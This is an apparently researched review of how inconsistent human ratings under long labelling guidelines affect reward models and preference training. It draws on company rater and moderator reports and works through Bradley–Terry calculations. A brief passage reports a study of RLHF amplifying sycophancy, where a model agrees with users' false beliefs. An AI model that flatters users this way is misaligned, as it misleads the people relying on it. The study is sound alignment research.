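*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found a similar pattern among five experts. The intraclass correlation was 0.94 for the Western diagnosis and 0.75 for instructions on how to use a medicine. These figures are for the average of the five experts' scores, which is more reliable than one expert's score. The equivalents for a single expert are about 0.76 and 0.37, both higher than any of the psychiatrists' figures.

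The effect of practice with a guideline is harder to isolate, because experienced raters have usually had feedback too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, two experts marked the words in German restaurant reviews that expressed an opinion about aspects such as food or service. Their agreement, measured by the overlap between their labels, rose from 63% to 77% over five batches. They discussed disagreements and refined the guideline after each batch, so the rise cannot be attributed to practice alone.

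Two students on an easier version of the task misread their written guideline and labelled every unmentioned aspect of a restaurant "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Student agreement was about 51% in two batches and at least 81% in the other three, and the researchers attribute the gap to this misreading. Someone checking the students' first few labels could have corrected it, but more practice or deep knowledge of restaurants would not have.

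Without such checks, practice may entrench a rater's own reading. Davis (2014) describes earlier studies in which essay raters became more self-consistent with experience but not necessarily closer to other raters. Bayerl and Paul's finding that agreement drops when experts and novices work together on intonation could have the same explanation. A developer who keeps raters for their self-consistency could therefore end up with experienced people who each follow a different interpretation of the guideline.

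## Reports from companies' rating and moderation work

The longest guideline of known length in the experiments was five pages long, but raters at large companies often work from far longer ones. A few of these documents are public, and leaks, interviews and surveys give some idea of how people use the rest.

### Real guidelines, short and long

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for people who rate its search results, is 182 pages long. Raters judge how well a web page achieves its purpose and how well a result meets a searcher's needs. Google often has them compare two sets of results side by side, which is a little like labelling a preference pair. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* treats the September 2025 edition as current.

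Google's manual for search quality raters shrank from 175 pages in 2020 to 167 in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). An update in January 2025 added 11 pages. Google lists four updates between September 2023 and September 2025, so long-serving raters also have to unlearn old versions.

About a third of the 85 pages on page quality are worked examples. Many of the rulings have exceptions, like the clauses of the invented health guideline. This is how Google wants raters to treat error pages and broken pages:

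| What the rater finds | Usual rating |
|---|---|
| A clear error message that helps the visitor | Medium |
| An error page made with unusual effort and originality | High, occasionally Highest |
| A page that is broken, probably for a short time | Low |
| A broken page on a site where many other pages have the same fault | Lowest |

Raters can only tell the last two apart by opening other pages on the same site. A rater short of time could easily skip that step, and no one could tell from the rating.

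Google tells raters to set aside their personal opinions, which makes the task prescriptive, but raters still have a lot to decide. In a 2023 guide to writing labelling guidelines, Yan counted 19 instructions to use judgement in an earlier edition of Google's guidelines. In the 2025 edition, Google also lets raters rate a page High or Low for reasons the guidelines don't cover.

Google tells raters not to struggle over page quality. If they can't decide between two ratings, they should give the lower one, and if they are torn between three, they should give the middle one. Two raters with similar doubts can therefore follow the rule correctly and still disagree. A rater who hesitates between Low and Medium gives Low, while a rater who also thinks the page might be High gives Medium.

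OpenAI's early instructions for comparing chatbot responses were much shorter. The appendix to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, includes an excerpt of about a page from the instructions for the final evaluations. For most tasks, raters were to value truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But a response could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. To apply this exception, raters had to make three judgements, two of which depended on what "much" and "slightly" meant.

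OpenAI also changed the raters' priorities during the project. It had asked them to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. A rater who still did so in the final evaluations would have made systematic errors under the new priorities.

In 2025 Reuters obtained a far longer Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, it has more than 200 pages and defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and the company confirmed it was genuine.

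PC Gamer reports that one clause allowed chatbots to make up information as long as they added a disclaimer. The same false claim could therefore be acceptable in one response and unacceptable in another, depending only on the disclaimer. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, acceptable responses were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Raters can use a list of what is acceptable to choose between two responses when only one breaks a rule. If both are acceptable, they need another guideline or must rely on their own taste.

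The document's most notorious clause permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta removed it after Reuters asked about it. Even if raters had applied that clause with perfect consistency, the labels would have been indefensible. The document shows what Meta approved but not how contractors applied it.

### Facebook's moderators in 2018 and 2019

Content moderation is the best-documented case of people working under long guidelines, although the main reports are now several years old. *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (Max Fisher, New York Times, 2018) describes more than 1,400 pages of moderation documents leaked by a Facebook employee. The documents were dozens of separate presentations and spreadsheets, with no master file. The rules on hate speech alone filled about 200 pages and divided posts into three tiers of severity.

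Facebook confirmed that the documents were genuine but said it had updated some of them. It described them as training material, while moderators told Fisher that they consulted them in their daily work and had only seconds to recall the rules that applied to each post. Some failures were unrelated to memory, such as a paperwork error that let an extremist group in Myanmar stay on the platform for months.

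Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), in The Verge, describes a moderation site in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the contractor Cognizant. Moderators there had Facebook's public rules, a longer internal version and about 15,000 words of further rulings called Known Questions. They also relied on advice from one another. Official changes usually came every two weeks, and smaller updates came almost daily.

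Much of this guidance appeared on an internal version of Facebook, which ranked posts by the attention they received rather than by date. During breaking news, managers sometimes posted conflicting instructions, and moderators saw them out of order. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. These moderators had read and remembered the guidance, but it was no longer in force. None of the experiments on guideline length would have detected this problem, because their raters' instructions stayed the same.

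Facebook later moved the Known Questions into its main internal guidelines so that moderators could search everything together. Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would leave this kind of moderation, and Meta dropped a number of its restrictions on speech in January 2025. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how moderators work today, but any company that often revises its rules could have the same trouble with outdated guidance.

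### What an accuracy score measures

Facebook wanted the Phoenix site's decisions to be 95% accurate. According to Newton, a second Cognizant employee checked about 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made in a week, and Facebook's staff rechecked some of those. A moderator who removed the right post for the wrong reason lost a point. The site's score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s.

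This measures how often moderators agreed with auditors, rather than how often they made errors. One moderator complained to Newton that a decision counted as accurate even if the moderator and the auditor had both let through an obvious heroin sale.

Auditing can also change how people label. Suppose an auditor checking labels under the health guideline has forgotten clause 3. The auditor would mark down a rater who correctly rejects the packet dose for the thirteen-month-old, but not a colleague who accepts it. Moderators in Phoenix worried about losing their jobs over low scores, which gave them good reason to learn what the auditor thinks instead of what the guideline requires. Accuracy scores could then rise while the labels followed the written rules less closely. The reports describe this incentive, but nobody has measured how often moderators acted on it.

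Small audits also give imprecise estimates of how often an individual rater agrees with the auditors. If auditors checked 50 randomly chosen decisions each week, a rater who agrees with them on 95% of decisions in the long run would score below 95% in about 46% of weeks. A clause that matters for one post in 100 would not come up in most weeks' audits.

Raters and auditors may misread a guideline in the same way. Comparing audited labels with those of the guideline's writers, as OpenAI did when hiring raters for InstructGPT, would help reveal such errors.

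### Raters of Google's AI

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated responses from Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics, but the new rule was that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their expertise.

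The guidance itself shows the change in wording, but the worry about its effect comes from a contractor, who had thought raters skipped tasks so that someone better qualified could do them. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work.

Google's reply is reasonable if raters score format and accuracy separately, but less convincing if they also have to give one overall verdict, because a rater who can't check the mathematics may favour the neater answer. The note about expertise helps only if it stays attached to the label and the label's users take it into account. Google's search manual instead lets raters release a task if they lack the expertise for it, and its examples include queries about cortisol secretion and a programming tool.

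Raters often complain that they have too little time. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for a 2025 article, which Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. One of them described having to complete dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each. Ten minutes might be enough to judge a short exchange, but not a long technical answer on a subject new to the rater.

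Any errors human raters make may also affect items that people don't label. Slashdot reports that WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train an automatic rater.

### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on people who rate ChatGPT's responses. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations. According to a summary of the internal documents in International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of ChatGPT's response and rate each from one to seven. OpenAI wants the chatbot to flatter users less, use fewer emojis and write in a more restrained, professional way.

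The guidance also covers how human ChatGPT may sound. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Tom's Hardware) reports that ChatGPT is allowed to tell a user that it found some information, but not to claim to be a chef or to know what an experience is like. Those examples are easy to classify, but raters may well disagree about a phrase such as "I'm glad that helped." In Huang and colleagues' small study, people agreed much more about invented personal details than about humanlike speech in general.

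A reviewer on the project said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is one person's account, and Tom's Hardware gives no example of a contradiction. But it fits the Facebook moderators' experience, and the professional raters in Rädsch and colleagues' survey also named unclear instructions as their biggest problem.

The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), includes rules for contractors who check other contractors' work. These reviewers must not use AI, even for grammar or translation. They also must not use AI detection software, described in the document as unreliable. If they suspect that a rater has used AI, they must judge the overall pattern and must not tell the rater what made them suspicious. According to another document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

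The rules show that the people running these projects expected some raters to use AI, but the only evidence of how many did is workers' impressions. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it catches.

Raters who secretly use AI could make agreement figures misleading. If several of them give the same pair to the same chatbot, their labels may match even though none of them has opened the guideline. Keeping the warning signs secret makes cheating harder to hide, but it also prevents an honest rater under suspicion from finding out what looked wrong. One of the signs is unusually fast work, which could equally come from experience.

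A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing responses at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst one. Random choices between two responses are right about half the time, but a rater who reliably picks the worse response is nearly always wrong. Shortening the guideline would not help, because neither behaviour is related to its length.

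### A survey of data workers, and why there are no error rates

The broadest evidence on training and time limits comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America's branch for Google workers. It combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought that time was often too short to do the work accurately.

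Workers also had little paid time between tasks to study a guideline. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Median pay was $15 an hour, while Tom's Hardware reports more than $50 an hour for Project Lily. Conditions on one project may therefore be a poor guide to those on another.

The union and TechEquity want to improve these conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Cox's articles also invite people who review prompts for AI companies to get in touch, which probably attracts dissatisfied people. Such accounts can still show that a problem exists, as with the six moderators who followed outdated posts, but not how often it occurs.

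To calculate an error rate, researchers would need a random sample of labels, the version of the guideline in force at the time, and correct labels from the people who wrote it. Workers' opinions of their own training are a poor substitute, because raters who feel unprepared may look up every clause and confident raters may misread one for months.

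## What preference-learning mathematics predicts from inconsistent labels

This section uses invented error rates, in place of measured ones, to calculate what a reward model would learn. The calculations show which kinds of inconsistency only weaken a distinction, such as the one clause 3 makes for children under two, and which kinds remove or reverse it.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. For the paracetamol pair, in which the guideline requires Response B:

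P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give B a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives it 90%. The formula also works backwards, turning the share of labels that favour B, p, into a score gap:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes training a reward model to minimise a total penalty. Each labelled pair adds ln(1 + exp(−gap)) to the total, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If many people label the same pair and the two scores can take any value, the best fit is the gap that predicts exactly the observed share of labels. When 90% of labels favour one response, its best-fit score is 2.20 higher than the other's.

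### Random flips

Suppose that careful raters would choose the required response 90% of the time, but each label then has a chance e of flipping through random error. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse this kind of error. The share of labels favouring the required response becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.90 and e = 0.2, the preference rate after flipping is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90, or 0.74. The score gap falls by about half, from 2.20 to 1.05, but the reward model still puts the responses in the right order. Flipping multiplies the distance between p and 50% by 1 − 2e, so the order reverses only if more than half the labels flip.

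A smaller gap matters in the next stage of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the odds of the AI model producing B rather than A by exp(gap / λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by just under 3. If λ is 0.1, even a gap of 0.10 multiplies them by 2.7. Training with a weak penalty can therefore turn a faint preference into a strong tendency, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it magnifies small errors in the scores in the same way.

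A developer who knows the flip rate, e, can correct for it. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the usual penalty for the given label by 1 − e, subtract e times the penalty for the opposite label, and divide the result by 1 − 2e. On average, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have produced.

The correction doesn't restore the lost information. In their analysis, a flip rate of e raises the limit on the trained model's error by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows by the square of that factor. At a flip rate of 20%, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels. The method also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, which is unlikely under a guideline with both easy items and edge cases.

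### Shortcuts and majority votes

Shared shortcuts, which some of the raters in earlier sections seem to have used, behave differently. Suppose raters who apply clause 3 choose the required response 95% of the time, while raters who stop at clause 2 choose it 10% of the time. If a share f of the raters apply the clause, the required response wins this share of the labels:

p = 0.95f + 0.10(1 − f)

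If half the raters apply the clause, the required response wins 52.5% of the time and the score gap is only 0.10. If 40% apply it, the required response wins 44% of the time, the gap is −0.24, and the reward model learns to prefer the packet dose. The preference reverses when about 47% of raters apply the clause, so two batches of labels from slightly different groups of raters could produce reward models with opposite preferences about infant doses.

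*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses an equivalent formula for raters whose judgement shifts under stress. Its main point, which also applies to raters who take shortcuts, is that collecting more labels from the same mix of people makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not change the average itself.

Majority voting again makes a shared error worse. If each rater has a 44% chance of choosing the required response, a majority of three chooses it 41% of the time, a majority of five 39%, and a majority of 101 about 11%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives how much rater error a simple majority can tolerate and still be the best possible way to combine labels. The usefulness of voting therefore depends on the kind and amount of error.

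An alternative is to estimate each rater's reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that add a number for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model, including for raters who systematically choose the wrong response. But comparisons alone can't always show who is reliable, because reversing every response's score and every rater's estimated reliability fits the labels equally well. A few labels from the guideline's writers could show which version is right.

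These methods would still struggle with the raters in the example. A rater who stops at clause 2 labels most pairs correctly and makes mistakes only when a child is under two, so a single reliability score for all of that rater's work would be high.

A shared bias can affect the scores even if it doesn't appear in every pair. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied raters who favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. They proved that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the model, which kind of response scores higher on average depends on the average score gap between the two kinds, not on which kind wins more pairs.

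Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the labels in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% in the tenth. The score gaps are 0.41 and −4.60, and their average across the ten pairs is slightly negative, so the correcting responses score higher on average. A few pairs on which raters almost always apply a clause can therefore outweigh many on which they have a mild bias the other way. Likewise, if a shortcut makes raters almost always wrong on a few edge cases, those cases can outweigh many on which raters mildly favour the correct response.

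### How many comparisons a rare clause needs

Even when the labels point in the right direction, there have to be enough of them to show it. If n people compare a pair, chance moves the observed win rate by up to about 0.98 / √n in either direction in 95% of samples. Setting this equal to the distance between p and 50% gives

n ≈ 0.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The last column of the table assumes that the clause matters in one preference pair per thousand.

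| What the raters do | Required response wins | Score gap | Comparisons needed | Preference pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful labelling | 90% | 2.20 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Same, with 20% random flips | 74% | 1.05 | 17 | 17,000 |
| Half use the shortcut | 52.5% | 0.10 | 1,540 | 1.5 million |
| 60% use the shortcut | 44% | −0.24 | 270, to establish the wrong order | 270,000 |

MultiPref, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues analysed, has 10,000 pairs. A dataset of that size would contain about ten pairs on which such a clause mattered. Those pairs could be enough if raters were careful, but we could learn nothing from them if half the raters used the shortcut.

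These are rough minimums. A sample of exactly this size has about an even chance of giving a clear answer, and an 80% chance would require about twice as many comparisons. The formula also treats every comparison as independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Their labels then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

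In other ways the figures may be too pessimistic. A reward model doesn't learn clause 3 in isolation, and could learn something about infants from pairs about other medicines or other risks to babies. A developer can also seek out edge cases. Collecting 1,540 comparisons on pairs that involve a child under two is far more practical than waiting for them to turn up among 1.5 million ordinary ones.

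With very few comparisons, the fitted scores can also strongly reverse a distinction. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that the standard penalty works badly for rarely compared pairs. If a pair has one label and nothing else limits the scores, the penalty keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap in favour of whichever response the rater chose. In the table's second row, that single label would be wrong 26% of the time.

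### When raters read one clause differently

When raters compare more than two responses to the same prompt, a reward model can rank them in an order that most raters would reject.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and how the rater interprets the instructions. The second example is the problem with clause 3, because the model's input includes the prompt and the responses but not whether the rater applied the clause.

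They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to labels pooled across hidden contexts ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the order of the observed win rates.

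The result assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

Suppose the paracetamol prompt has a third response, C, which also repeats the packet dose but buries it in a rambling lecture. Suppose also that 60% of raters apply clause 3. They rank B first, then A, then C, because A and C both break the clause and A is clearer. The other 40% stop at clause 2 and rank A first, then C, then B. They put C above B because it at least gives a dose.

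| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear packet dose | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B: no dose, ring a pharmacist | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| C: packet dose in a lecture | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

Most raters applied the clause correctly and preferred B to both alternatives, but A gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to C. The fitted scores predict that A will beat B 58% of the time, although only 40% of the labels for that pair favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar abstract example, in which 60% of people prefer one option to a second but the second gets the higher score.

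With these three responses, B comes first only if more than two-thirds of raters apply the clause. That threshold depends on which responses are compared. Suppose we add a fourth response that refuses to give a dose, as B does, but rudely. Everyone prefers B to this response, and the 60% who apply the clause prefer it to A. B's average rises to 73%, A's falls to 60%, and B comes first although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. This could easily happen in practice because AI models tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

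Voting helps in this example. If the developer takes a majority vote among many raters on every pair before fitting the scores, B wins both of its comparisons and comes first. This amounts to switching to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these comparisons they win. Small panels may not be enough. The majority in a panel of three would favour B 65% of the time, just short of the two-thirds it needs, while the majority in a panel of five would favour it 68% of the time. Majority voting would reinforce the error if only 40% of raters applied the clause.

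*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. But with only one rater, the majority is just that rater's label, so this does not protect against a shortcut that many raters use.

Labels also don't show how serious a mistake would be. The raters who choose B may think a packet dose could harm the baby, while those who choose A may find A only slightly more convenient, but both choices count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from such comparisons, because populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical labels.

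### Whether noise averages out

Inconsistent labels can cancel out in a large dataset, but only under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores keep their order if each response's perceived quality varies randomly and independently, with the same distribution for each response, and small errors are possible. Randomly flipping labels at a constant rate below 50% also preserves the order, because it changes every response's average win rate by the same formula.

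Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found something similar when a large AI model supplied the labels. Random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still improved with more data according to the same general law, although averaging out the noise took more comparisons. But they measured average performance, and their noise was independent across labels.

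A reward model can perform well on average even if it has failed to learn one clause of the guidelines. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and shows that a model that matches noisy labels closely enough will probably do this. However, if clause 3, which covers infants, matters in one pair per thousand, a model could order 99.9% of pairs correctly and still get every pair involving an infant wrong.

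Random errors can also violate the condition that errors be equally common on every pair. In the three-response example, suppose every rater now understands clause 3 and intends to apply it. A and C both break the clause, so raters can compare them without it and always get that pair right. Comparing either of them with B requires the clause, and tired raters slip at random on 40% of those comparisons. This produces the same table as before, and A again comes first. Most labels on every pair are correct, but the errors are concentrated on the pairs that need the difficult clause. More data would not correct the ranking, even with a perfectly flexible reward model.

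Without repeat ratings, these labels can't show whether 40% of raters misread the clause or all raters forget it 40% of the time.

The limited flexibility of real reward models creates further ways to lose a distinction. Developers often use regularisation, a penalty on large values that discourages a model from fitting quirks in its data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard penalty of this kind still leaves the responses in Borda order when every response has its own independent score. A real reward model instead uses the same internal weights to score all responses, so the weights needed to reflect a rare clause must also fit patterns that appear throughout the data.

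Suppose one weight represents clause 3 and adds w to the score of a response that follows it. On pairs involving infants, the forbidden response has an advantage of 0.5 because it looks more helpful, a preference the model has learned from ordinary pairs. Training minimises the average Bradley–Terry penalty over the whole dataset plus 0.005w². If 90% of labels on the infant pairs favour the required response, the result depends on how common those pairs are:

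| Share of pairs involving the clause | Final score gap in favour of the required response |
|---|---|
| Any share, without regularisation | 2.20 |
| One in 10 | 1.06 |
| One in 1,000 | −0.45 |

In the last row, the reward model scores the packet dose higher, although raters rejected it in nine labels out of ten. Following the clause would require a larger weight, and the regularisation penalty for that weight would exceed the gain in fit on so few pairs. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the proportion of infant pairs would stay the same. The developer would have to relax the regularisation or raise the proportion of pairs on which the clause matters.

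A model can also be too simple to represent a distinction. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model which only adds up weighted features can reverse a preference that every rater shares, even with complete data. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order. Large reward models are much less restricted because they can learn new features, though later work extended the result to some richer models.

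## Training runs on inconsistent labels

According to the previous section's calculations, random errors shrink a distinction, while shared errors can erase or reverse it. Researchers have often tested the effect of random errors, usually by flipping labels on purpose, but they have tested the effect of shared errors much less.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test at Google, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote conversational replies and summaries of Reddit posts, and the response with the higher score in each pair counted as the better one.

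The researchers made up to half of these labels wrong by flipping labels at random, by flipping them more often when the two scores were close, or by adding random noise to each score before comparing them. They then trained the smaller model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and counted how often the large model scored the trained model's responses above the original model's.

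Another 10 points of label error reduced this win rate by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, but could reduce it by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. Training still improved the model slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

This matches the prediction for random flips. When 30% of labels are flipped, reaching a given accuracy should take about 6 times as many labels as with no flips, rising to about 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a fixed number of labels, performance should fall slowly at first and then quickly as the flip rate rises.

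The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same error rate. The kind of error could still matter, because in all three the better response was still more likely to win each comparison. None of them resembled the errors of a group of raters who mostly miss the same clause.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. Keeping the model closer to its original behaviour didn't help, and randomly switching off more of its internal units during training made things worse. Discarding close pairs helped when errors were concentrated among them. The best threshold removed more than half the data, but much stricter filtering did harm. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which were equally common among close and clear pairs. The filter also used the large model's own scores to identify close pairs exactly, whereas a developer with real labels would have to estimate which pairs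 were close.

A 2026 successor, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in real preference datasets. The table averages four of its test settings and shows how often the trained model beat the model it started from:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 85% |
| 20% | 70% | 83% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

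Flipping a second 20% of the labels again reduced performance more than flipping the first 20%. Dr. DPO's performance fell less, but it was also better before any labels were flipped. Dr. DPO may have been reducing the effect of errors already in the data, or it may be a better training method in general.

Errors in the data also harm models that learn from problems with checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and measurable losses when 20–30% of the data was wrong. With half the data wrong, improved algorithms still did worse than the standard algorithm did on clean data. That setting has no raters or preferences, so the results are little help in estimating how much accuracy a developer would lose from inconsistent comparisons.

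### Why raters' errors are different

Flipping labels at random is common because it is easy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it a standard protocol, meant to represent human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. But raters' mistakes cluster on certain pairs. For example, a rater who has forgotten clause 3 of the invented health guideline will make more of their mistakes on pairs about infants. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that labels on a graded scale can also be wrong by different amounts.

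Estimates of the errors in real datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 4% of the labels are noisy in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences from Stanford. Either the SHP estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. If 48% of the labels were flipped at random, no reward model could match more than about 52% of them, but Gao and colleagues list one that matched about 74%.

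*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated patterned errors of this kind by making flipped labels more common on pairs with an irrelevant feature. When the features followed a bell curve, these flips did no more damage to the direction of the learned preference than random flips did. With lopsided features, the training methods differed more. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to suspect labels, had the lowest error and became very good at detecting flips on clear-cut pairs, but no method could undo flips on close calls.

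Missing clause 3 produces a clear-cut error, but the encouraging results for such errors come from a simulation that flipped only 5% or 10% of labels. If most raters miss the clause, the correct labels will be the ones that look suspicious.

### Errors that raters share

In *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) compared random and shared errors. They simulated five raters who decided whether each of 1,000 documents contained a certain concept. The concept was present in 20% of the documents, and the researchers knew every correct label because they had generated the documents.

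The researchers ran 63,000 simulations and compared Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, with F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Some simulated raters made random slips. Others misjudged the importance of particular document features, either in different directions, so their biases cancelled out, or all in the same direction.

At any given level of agreement, labels with shared errors were the least accurate. Labels with individual biases that cancelled out were more accurate than labels with random slips. Oschatz and colleagues conclude that both individual and shared biases "must be avoided at all costs", but their results support this much better for shared biases.

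They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on labels chosen in three ways: using one rater's label for each document, taking a majority vote, or keeping only the documents on which every rater agreed. They tested the model against held-out labels chosen in the same way, and again against the correct labels.

The first test slightly understated the model's real accuracy when it used labels from one rater or a majority vote, but overstated it when it used unanimous labels. When alpha was 0.4 and raters shared a bias, the measured F1 was too high by 0.15 to 0.2 on average, and by as much as 0.5 in some runs. Requiring unanimity had removed the difficult documents from both the test and the training data, and the remaining labels still contained the shared bias.

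Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the raters who supplied its training data could mislead a developer in the same way. If those raters all miss clause 3, a reward model that favours infant doses will pass the test.

The researchers recommend one rater per document or a majority vote as the best source of training data, but the comparison they report measures how well a developer can estimate a model's accuracy, not which labels produce the most accurate model. The study also used yes-or-no labels and a model with three inputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that reward models would absorb shared errors too, because neural networks often tolerate random noise but ordinary training doesn't remove errors that lean one way. The evidence it cites comes from research on other kinds of neural network. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two real preference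 datasets did lean in a particular direction.

### Training on real disagreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses real disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement. Its method estimates each rater's reliability and uses it to infer the most likely preference for each pair. It drops pairs that look like ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

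The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 30.3% before this training. The score is the share of its responses that an AI judge preferred to those of a version of GPT-4, adjusted for length.

| Training method | MultiPref, ordinary labels | MultiPref, reliability-weighted | HelpSteer2, ordinary labels | HelpSteer2, reliability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
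| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |

Training on ordinary HelpSteer2 labels made the model worse with two of the three methods. SimPO cut the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 36.9% to 6.1%. IPO used the same dataset and improved the model on both tests. The harm therefore depended heavily on the training method, so inconsistent labels can't fully explain it.

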